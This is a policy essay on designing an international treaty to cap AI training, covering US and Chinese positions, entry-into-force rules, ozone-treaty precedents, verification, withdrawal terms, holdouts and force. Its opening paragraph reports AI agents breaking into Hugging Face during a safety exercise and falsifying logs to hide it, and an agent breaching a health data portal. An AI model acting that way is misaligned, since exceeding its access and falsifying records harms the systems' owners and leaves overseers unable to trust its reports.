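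Some of the warning signs may have appeared already. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Washington and Beijing responded with the incident channel, and neither proposed a pause. If those events don't justify braking, negotiators would have to define what does, which would be nearly as hard as agreeing on a cap.

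### Washington's refusal

Under the test for a credible threat, Trump's public estimates all point towards refusal. He thinks the lead is about twice as long as Epoch AI's average, which raises the gain he expects. He calls the technology almost completely good, which lowers the danger he sees. No group of countries could easily impose sanctions on the United States, though China could withhold minerals. In June Bessent named China getting ahead as America's biggest risk on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). An administration that ranks the dangers in that order will see little value in joining a treaty.

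An American refusal would leave the race unrestrained, and the administration appears to prefer even that to an agreement. In the earlier example, a government would prefer the race only if it believed racing added less than one percentage point to the chance of losing control. Nobody outside the White House knows what figure, if any, the president has in mind, but his speeches are consistent with a very low one.

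The observable signs mostly agree. Vance, Kratsios and Trump gave the same reasons to different audiences over 21 months, and named no condition under which they would accept international limits. The administration has also accepted the cost of lost chip sales to protect the US lead, though McGuire would recommend the same controls as a route to an agreement.

The refusal may not be permanent, for two reasons. The administration separates "globalist" regulation from dealings with Xi, and has accepted more from him in private talks than in any UN text. The policy also rests on Trump's judgement, and he has changed his mind about technology and China before. In 2025 he blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them, and in December agreed to let China buy the more powerful H200. His officials have disagreed over chips too, although Bessent played this down in November.

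In 2026, agents escaping from a test led to a channel for warnings but not to limits. To change Trump's position, an event would probably have to kill people, damage something voters notice, or persuade him that American companies could not control their own systems. A test result showing that China had caught up would remove the lead he wants to protect, which could make him more open to limits but might also make him race harder.

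### Beijing's refusal

China has not announced a refusal, so the result of the test is less certain. Its expected gain from continuing depends on whether its leaders think they can overtake the United States. China looks able to close a gap of seven or eight months in test scores, but not the gap in chip production, where it produces 2% as much computing power. Chinese companies have kept pace so far partly by using more efficient methods and foreign chips, which each new American control makes harder to get. A Chinese leader who looked only at chip production should want to freeze the race soon, while one who looked at test scores might prefer to wait.

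Judging by Xi's speech and the TC260 document, Beijing probably considers the danger greater than Washington does. It probably also doubts that the United States would comply. The first belief favors a treaty and the second weighs against one, and outsiders can't measure the strength of either.

The signs from China are mixed as well. It has begun to build rules that a party to a treaty would need, including a compute threshold in its draft export controls and planned standards that would cover development, though it would want both even without a treaty. Its preference for domestic chips over H200s leaves it with less computing power now and would help it in a long race, but it would also be a sensible precaution against further American controls. Consistent official statements add little evidence, because China is a party-state.

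The strongest evidence that China is bargaining is the complaint about export controls that McGuire heard about in Geneva, because it is a specific grievance that Washington could remove. McGuire reads the complaint as proof that China wants technology and does not care about safety, but it could just as well come from a government willing to accept a treaty in return for concessions. Washington could test the two readings by offering to relax controls on chips in monitored data centres if China admitted inspectors by a fixed date. McGuire would be wrong about the most important point if China took the offer, and right if it asked for the chips but refused the inspectors.

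Taiwan complicates this. Xi raised it at the same Shenzhen meeting where he spoke about AI, and China has already broken off one set of arms control talks over it. If Beijing walked out of the AI dialogue after an American arms sale to Taiwan, observers would learn little from it about Beijing's view of AI.

| Position | Verdict in late November 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| US: no regulation of AI by the UN or another international body | Settled, at least until January 2029 | The administration supports an international body with power to inspect AI companies |
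| US: no cap on training, even with China alone | Settled for now, but dependent on the president | Trump names a danger that would justify a mutual limit, or asks Congress for power to halt private training |
| China: no offer to cap or slow training | Conditional, on thin evidence | Settled if China turns down chips offered in return for inspections; close to ending if it proposes a numerical limit of its own |
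| China: no endorsement of the 2024 and 2026 declarations on military AI | Conditional on the forum and wording | China publishes the Shenzhen understanding and defines the decisions that it covers |

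## Drafting so that more states sign, and acting when one does not

Neither Washington nor Beijing would have signed a cap on AI training in late 2026, and better wording alone would not have changed that. If either government changes its mind, the treaty's wording will affect how many other states can delay it, what they gain by joining and how easily they can leave.

### Who can keep the treaty from starting

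A drafter can have the treaty enter into force once every state on a fixed list has joined, once states that together hold a given share of the world's AI computing power have joined, or once two founders have joined. The table applies these rules to five states with invented shares: A has 55%, B 20%, C 10%, D 8% and E 7%. Under a share rule, one state can block the treaty by itself if the other four together hold less than the required share.

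| States that must ratify | Who can block the treaty alone | Smallest share covered at the start |
|---|---|---|
| All five | A, B, C, D and E | 100% |
| Any with 85% between them | A and B | 85% |
| Any with 70% between them | A | 70% |
| Any with 40% between them | Nobody, but B, C, D and E each can once A has refused | 45% |
| A and B | A and B | 75% |

With a fixed list of states that must ratify, each government knows it will not have to stop before its rivals do. But every state on the list gains a veto, which is why the nuclear test ban has still not taken effect after thirty years. A share rule lets the treaty start without the small holders, but if a large holder refuses, smaller ones can gain a veto too. In the 40% row, once A has refused, the others have 45% between them, so any state with more than 5% can block the treaty. Russia gained its power over the Kyoto Protocol in the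 same way.

Share rules also fit the actual distribution of chips poorly. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 72% of computing capacity and China about 10%. American ratification alone would satisfy a 70% rule, and no president would accept a cap that could take effect while China remained outside it. China's ratification would be necessary only if the threshold were above 90%. Negotiators would also have to agree whether a chip counts for the country where it is located, its owner's country or its user's country. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer avoided a similar argument by using each country's estimated consumption in 1986. But no government has a reliable count of the world's AI chips, and the treaty's inspectors would produce one only after the treaty took effect.

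Starting with two founders creates the fewest vetoes and gives them to the two states whose refusal would ruin the agreement anyway. But Washington and Beijing would have to stop while the makers of chips and chip-making machines remained free to supply others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty used a mixture, requiring ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any forty other states. It took effect twenty months after it opened for signature. No single smaller country could hold it up, because any forty would do.

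An AI treaty could start its obligations at different times. The two founders could be required to keep chip registers immediately, and the training cap could begin when the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea had ratified and inspectors had an arrangement with Taiwan. This would give the chip-making economies a veto over the cap, though a waiver would limit the effect of that veto. The 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America set strict conditions for entry into force but let any state waive them and be bound immediately. Most of the region did so within a decade, but Brazil and Chile waited until 1994.

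No entry rule will get a government to join a treaty it doesn't want. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), by the economist Scott Barrett, describes several European offers to cut emissions if other rich countries did the same. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon tax on that condition, then dropped it when the others refused.

### Why states joined the ozone treaty

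Barrett argues that a climate treaty must get states to join, get them to comply and require large cuts at the same time. Nearly every country joined the UN's 1992 climate convention and complied with it perfectly, because it did not require them to cut emissions. Canada joined the Kyoto Protocol, which did require cuts, and in 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30% above its target.

His example of a treaty that works is the World Trade Organization. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the organisation's judges ruled against them. Its rules then allowed the European Union to respond with its own tariffs, and the EU chose products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state in presidential elections. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the EU's were due to start. The EU was willing to carry out its threat,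 and the United States had too much to lose from leaving the organisation.

Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when no member has an incentive to leave, even though no higher authority can make it stay (*Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*). The Montreal Protocol came close to this by restricting trade with non-parties, banning CFC imports from them starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that these bans kept manufacturers from moving to a country outside the treaty and selling back to the parties. Non-parties that proved they were meeting the treaty's limits could apply for an exemption. A similar provision in an AI treaty would suit Taiwan.

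Invented numbers show how such a ban can tip the balance. Ten similar states trade with one another. Each trading partner is worth 2 to a state, and meeting the treaty's limits costs it 4. If three others have joined, a state that joins pays 4 and loses its trade with six outsiders, a total cost of 16, while staying out loses it three partners, a cost of 6. If six others have joined, joining costs 10 and staying out costs 12. Nobody wants to join early, but nobody wants to be left out at the end. (The ozone layer itself doesn't affect the choice, because a state benefits from the others' cuts whether it joins or not.)

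Without a trade ban, each state would gain by leaving the cuts to others, whatever the others did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. *Earth stewardship* credits Barrett with the idea of turning this into a coordination problem, in which a state prefers to cut if most others do. The remaining difficulty is getting enough states to join that the rest prefer to cut too. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least eleven parties with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the first countries to ratify did not have to cut off their trade alone.

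According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations later ratified it. Trade bans were one reason. Another, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, was that rich countries agreed to help pay poorer countries' costs and to share technology. India, which had planned to expand its CFC production, at first resisted joining. Both India and China joined after governments created a fund for these payments in 1990, so it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the bans. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that trade liberalisation was associated with faster ratification of the protocol's later amendments. This supports the trade explanation,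 although governments that open their markets may also be more willing to sign environmental treaties.

Trade limits don't always bring in a large country. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, points to similar clauses in the treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste and suggests they could broaden American participation in a climate agreement. But the United States has never ratified the hazardous waste treaty, and it trades waste with parties under separate agreements, which the treaty permits.

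### Whether AI resembles the ozone case

AI chips are easier to withhold than CFCs, which many countries could make. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. If the United States and China founded the treaty together, most other governments would already be past the tipping point when they decided whether to join. Trade measures can therefore help secure the later signatures but not those of the two founders, which are the hardest to get, because no group of smaller countries could impose comparable losses on either of them.

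*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists other advantages of the ozone case. The harm was easy to explain, scientists agreed on the cause, companies had substitutes, and most countries expected to gain more than they paid. AI does not clearly have any of these advantages. DuPont could sell a replacement for CFCs, but a company forbidden to train a more capable general model could offer only specialised systems and its existing models.

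Staying outside an AI treaty may also become more attractive as others join. The last country developing advanced AI might expect to dominate the rest, whereas the last one making CFCs would have had a shrinking market. In the ten-state example, if a holdout gains 1 for each state that stops, the tipping point moves from six other members to eight. If it gains 2 for each, the gain cancels its lost trade and it will never join. Denying a holdout chips matters more than denying it ordinary trade, because without chips it cannot turn the others' restraint into a lead.

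Rewards can bring in states before penalties become practical. The MIRI team proposes giving members access to the coalition's data centres for useful applications, and having rich parties pay part of poorer ones' costs. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals for a joint international AI laboratory and for using trade as an incentive, much as the EU's AI Act does by keeping non-compliant systems off the European market. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) finds that security agreements often offer benefits to attract and keep members, and that many international bodies cannot directly enforce their rules. Sharing access to data centres is safer than sharing chips, because sharing chips creates new national stockpiles that inspectors would have to find.

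The order of rewards and punishments also matters. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* describes a mathematical model in which the best policy offers only rewards while few cooperate, then switches to punishment once cooperation passes a certain level. According to the paper, governments probably could not follow this policy, because punishment is very difficult to arrange in international agreements. Barrett likewise warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends separate but linked climate agreements for different gases and industries, each with the enforcement best suited to it.

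Applied to AI, Barrett's approach would put chip tracking, training limits and research restrictions in separate agreements. Suppliers could enforce the chip agreement through export licences. The United States could join the agreements on chips and training even if its courts would strike down a ban on publishing research. The drawback is that better training methods would keep weakening the training limits, which is why the MIRI draft puts everything in one text.

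### Leaving each state its own institutions

An obligation of result requires a state to achieve a particular outcome but lets it choose the means. The Montreal Protocol capped each country's consumption of ozone-depleting substances, and governments could meet the cap with quotas, taxes or bans. An AI treaty could require that nobody in a party's territory trains a model above the limit, and that other parties can confirm this, without prescribing a type of agency or court procedure. The United States could then use licences that companies may challenge in court, and China could use ministries under Party control.

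The weakness is that other parties would learn of a failure only from its result, and nobody can undo the creation of a superintelligence. The treaty should therefore add a few duties that outsiders can observe earlier, such as keeping chip registers, reporting power readings and giving notice of large training runs. Article IX of the MIRI draft is fairly flexible, since a party may give the work to an existing agency. But it would allow auditors supplied by the United States and China to work inside high-risk organisations in other countries, which many governments would find harder to accept than a numerical limit.

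Inspection can be flexible too. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing:

- security features built into the chips, which record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
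- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each verification method could in principle verify compliance alone if fully developed. A treaty could set a required level of confidence and let each state propose the combination of methods it finds least objectionable. A government that rejects whistleblower protection, for example, could accept more verification devices instead.

States cannot make that exchange yet. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical methods until engineers solve a long list of problems. The three methods that rely on people need less preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on whether staff stay loyal to a secret project and lie well. Baker and colleagues' study also covers only thousands of chips running for several months. Under the MIRI drafters' assumptions, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform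 about 4 × 10^25 operations, 40 times the level at which the MIRI ban begins. The less intrusive methods would therefore suit a higher cap better.

### How a state may leave

A government is more likely to sign if it can leave later, but an easy exit makes its signature worth less to the other signatories. In July 2026 Finke surveyed the exit terms of arms-control and environmental treaties and found that no treaty specified when its purpose would be complete. The exit terms mainly covered states that wanted to leave before then.

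| Treaty | Notice of withdrawal | Use of the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years, after a minimum term | Japan, in 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | None |
| New START | 3 months | None, though Russia suspended its participation |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months, or longer if the state is at war | None |
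| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after the first three years | United States, twice |

Finke gives the notice period for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X of the treaty sets it at three. The survey suggests that a treaty may not be safe just because nobody has used its withdrawal clause, since the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention without leaving it.

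Finke proposes that states give four months' notice before withdrawing from an AI treaty. He imagines that a state outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. He wants the parties to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data centre takes twelve months, but one company finished a frontier facility in about four, so he chose four. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

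He assumes a limit so high that reaching it takes roughly a whole frontier data centre. Under the MIRI limit, 1,000 H100s would reach the banned level in about twelve days, and a state could install that many in an existing building. Four months' notice could not keep the parties ahead of such a project. He also considers only the state that wants to leave. The states that stay need time to negotiate with it or prepare for its departure, which is a reason for longer notice.

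Scher and colleagues make leaving much harder. During the twelve months' notice in their draft, the departing state must hand over or permanently disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster above 16 H100s. A president who gave notice in January 2029 and obeyed this rule would leave the treaty a year later without the data centres needed to resume the race. He might ignore the rule, so Scher and colleagues also mention stronger options, such as switches that let China and the United States permanently shut down each other's clusters. Terms this strict would protect the agreement for as long as both governments obeyed them, but they could also deter either one from signing.

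Finke would also limit the treaty to five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the training limit. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A short term makes signing less frightening, but Finke admits that companies could spend the last years preparing for a surge and that lobbyists would concentrate on the renewal. The treaty would also expire by default, since extending it requires agreement. A drafter who fears an accidental end could reverse this, so that the cap continued unless the parties agreed to lift it.

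Even without a withdrawal clause, a state may sometimes leave a treaty under the Vienna Convention, and in rare cases it may do so by citing a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks it might count as such a change if a rival outside the treaty came close to developing more advanced AI. He would omit the clause only if no such rival had a realistic chance of developing it.

### Small steps first, or limits at once

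Scher and colleagues outline a slower path with six stages. In the first, the American and Chinese governments make a joint pledge against AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure. In the second, they set up secure channels, tell each other confidentially about their most powerful systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs. They negotiate limits and test ways to check compliance in the third stage, and the full agreement takes effect only in the fourth. The last two stages cover research on controlling superintelligence and, eventually, building it safely. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles a step from the second stage, although neither government has made the first-stage pledge.

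The ozone treaties are a good precedent for moving in stages. In March 1985 governments signed a convention that committed them to research but set no limits, and thirty months later they agreed on the first cuts in the Montreal Protocol. Kyoto's designers also meant it as a first step towards lower limits and more countries, but it is a bad precedent. Barrett argues that lower limits could not work because the protocol had no effective way to keep states in or make them comply. A staged AI agreement should therefore introduce its means of enforcement, such as chip tracking, before its strict limits.

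In August 2026 Barnett, who also works at MIRI, warned that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI while they waited. He identified fifteen ways this could happen and judged how easily governments could reverse each.

| Reversing it would be | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | States refuse inspections; AI companies gain political influence; threats of enforcement are weak | 4 |
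| Difficult | Chips spread to untracked sites; society comes to depend on AI | 6 |
| Almost impossible | Training methods improve; someone builds or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | 5 |

Three of the four reversible problems are political, and all five of the nearly irreversible ones are technical. Politics could improve at any time, but a government that waits for that loses technical options that are nearly impossible to recover. For example, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few can run it afterwards. The parameters of the largest public models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted.

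How much harm a delay does depends on how fast training methods improve. The MIRI drafters assume that the operations needed to train a given capability fall threefold each year, but Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold. After two years of talks, a capability that now takes 10^24 operations would take about 10^23 at the slower rate. At the faster rate it would take less than 3 × 10^20, which the 16 H100s that anyone may own without supervision under the MIRI draft could perform in about five hours. The estimates are too far apart to show when the opportunity will end, but if the highest is right, the draft's numbers would be obsolete before a treaty negotiated over two years took effect.

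Barnett concludes that governments should act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that people seldom do this. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe without knowing exactly how much they needed. They did not contribute enough to be sure of avoiding it, even when a warning had narrowed the range. Drawing also on earlier work, the paper suggests that the uncertainty may have to shrink to between 30% and 10% of the threshold before groups act together. Nobody knows the dangerous level of AI training anywhere near that precisely. An agreed limit on the number of training operations would at least give governments a definite line to defend, even if it were somewhat arbitrary.

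Some measures require little sacrifice now but would be very hard to introduce later. Barnett recommends chips that report their location, cloud access instead of direct sales for small buyers, and controls that keep chip production in a few countries. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the idea of an international ban on putting data centres in submarines or bunkers, and argues that early agreements against secrecy may be critical to later trust. Such a ban is easiest to sign while few governments have sites like these to give up.

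Negotiators could combine the two approaches by setting dates in advance. The cap could take effect two years after the founders exchanged chip registers, unless both voted to postpone it. A government that had lost interest would then have to withdraw openly, whereas under the six-stage plan it could let the talks stall.

### When a state stays outside

Scher and colleagues at MIRI expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states, and to suppress AI development in the rest enough that it poses no threat. They add that a holdout's chips would wear out and become obsolete, so its computing capacity would shrink if nobody replaced them. It is plausible that countries that buy their chips and cloud services from the two powers would join.

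The second half is much less certain. A holdout can do harm without building a superintelligence. The MIRI team warns that it could attract some of the few researchers able to advance the field, host secret projects for treaty members, or develop methods that need fewer chips. Watching it also costs money, which might discourage smaller countries from joining. The team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can respond to a state that seeks forbidden technology, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and repeated sabotage did not end Iran's programme. Both cases show that other states can make a forbidden project slower and more expensive, but an AI treaty would have to stop it.

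Under the MIRI draft, a member accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council can then order more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. Parties should normally begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, whether or not the target is a member. If these fail, Article XII allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres.

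A party needs credible evidence before it acts, and its response must be necessary and proportionate. It must state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. Other parties agree not to retaliate. But a single state may act without the council's permission, and the council reviews the operation only afterwards. The council acts by consensus and nothing in the article bars the attacker from voting, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

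### The case against using force

Article XII faces a serious legal objection. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is hard to classify as either. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel had called self-defence. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined it, and the Charter prevails over other treaties when they conflict.

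Scher and colleagues reply that the threat could develop too quickly for a state to wait, and that countries take such action whether or not it is lawful. They cite the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases do not show that such action is lawful. Their better argument is that written rules could restrain behaviour that would otherwise have no rules. A drafter could put the use of force on firmer legal ground by requiring Security Council approval, but Russia, Britain or France could then use a veto to protect a holdout.

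Force could also start a war. The drafters answer that strikes would be a last resort with narrow targets, and that the threat is needed to deter a government that wrongly thinks superintelligence would benefit it. Barnett acknowledges that leaders may be unwilling to carry out such threats, but thinks leaders worried enough to stop their own projects would probably act against someone else's.

A strike makes sense only if it is expected to prevent more harm than it causes. If it has a 5% chance of causing a nuclear war, and a government considers nuclear war one tenth as bad as human extinction, the strike would be justified only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. If the intelligence about the project had only an even chance of being correct, stopping a real project would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than one percentage point.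 The invasion of Iraq in 2003 followed a confident misreading of the evidence about its weapons, and a data centre is harder to assess from outside than most weapons sites.

Critics also fear that governments would use the treaty to control their own people. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse powers to control computing centrally, monitor training and track researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and control might rest with one to ten people. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries.

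Their comparison is weaker than it looks, because they also argue that developers are not on course to make a superintelligence that obeys anyone. If they are right, the main benefit of the treaty is survival, and its effect on political freedom needs a separate defence. The safeguards would also work unevenly, since researchers could challenge surveillance in court in the United States but not in China. An international duty to track researchers would give the Chinese government another justification for doing so. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting verification to very large computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any use of monitoring equipment to shut chips down. Removing the duty to track individuals would reduce the danger further, but it would also weaken the limits on research.

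None of these measures would work if the holdout were the United States or China. Other countries could not credibly threaten force against either, and the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments would be reluctant to withhold chip technology from the United States, which protects them. They could still agree among themselves to track what they sell and to train inspectors, which would shorten the delay if the holdout later decided to join.
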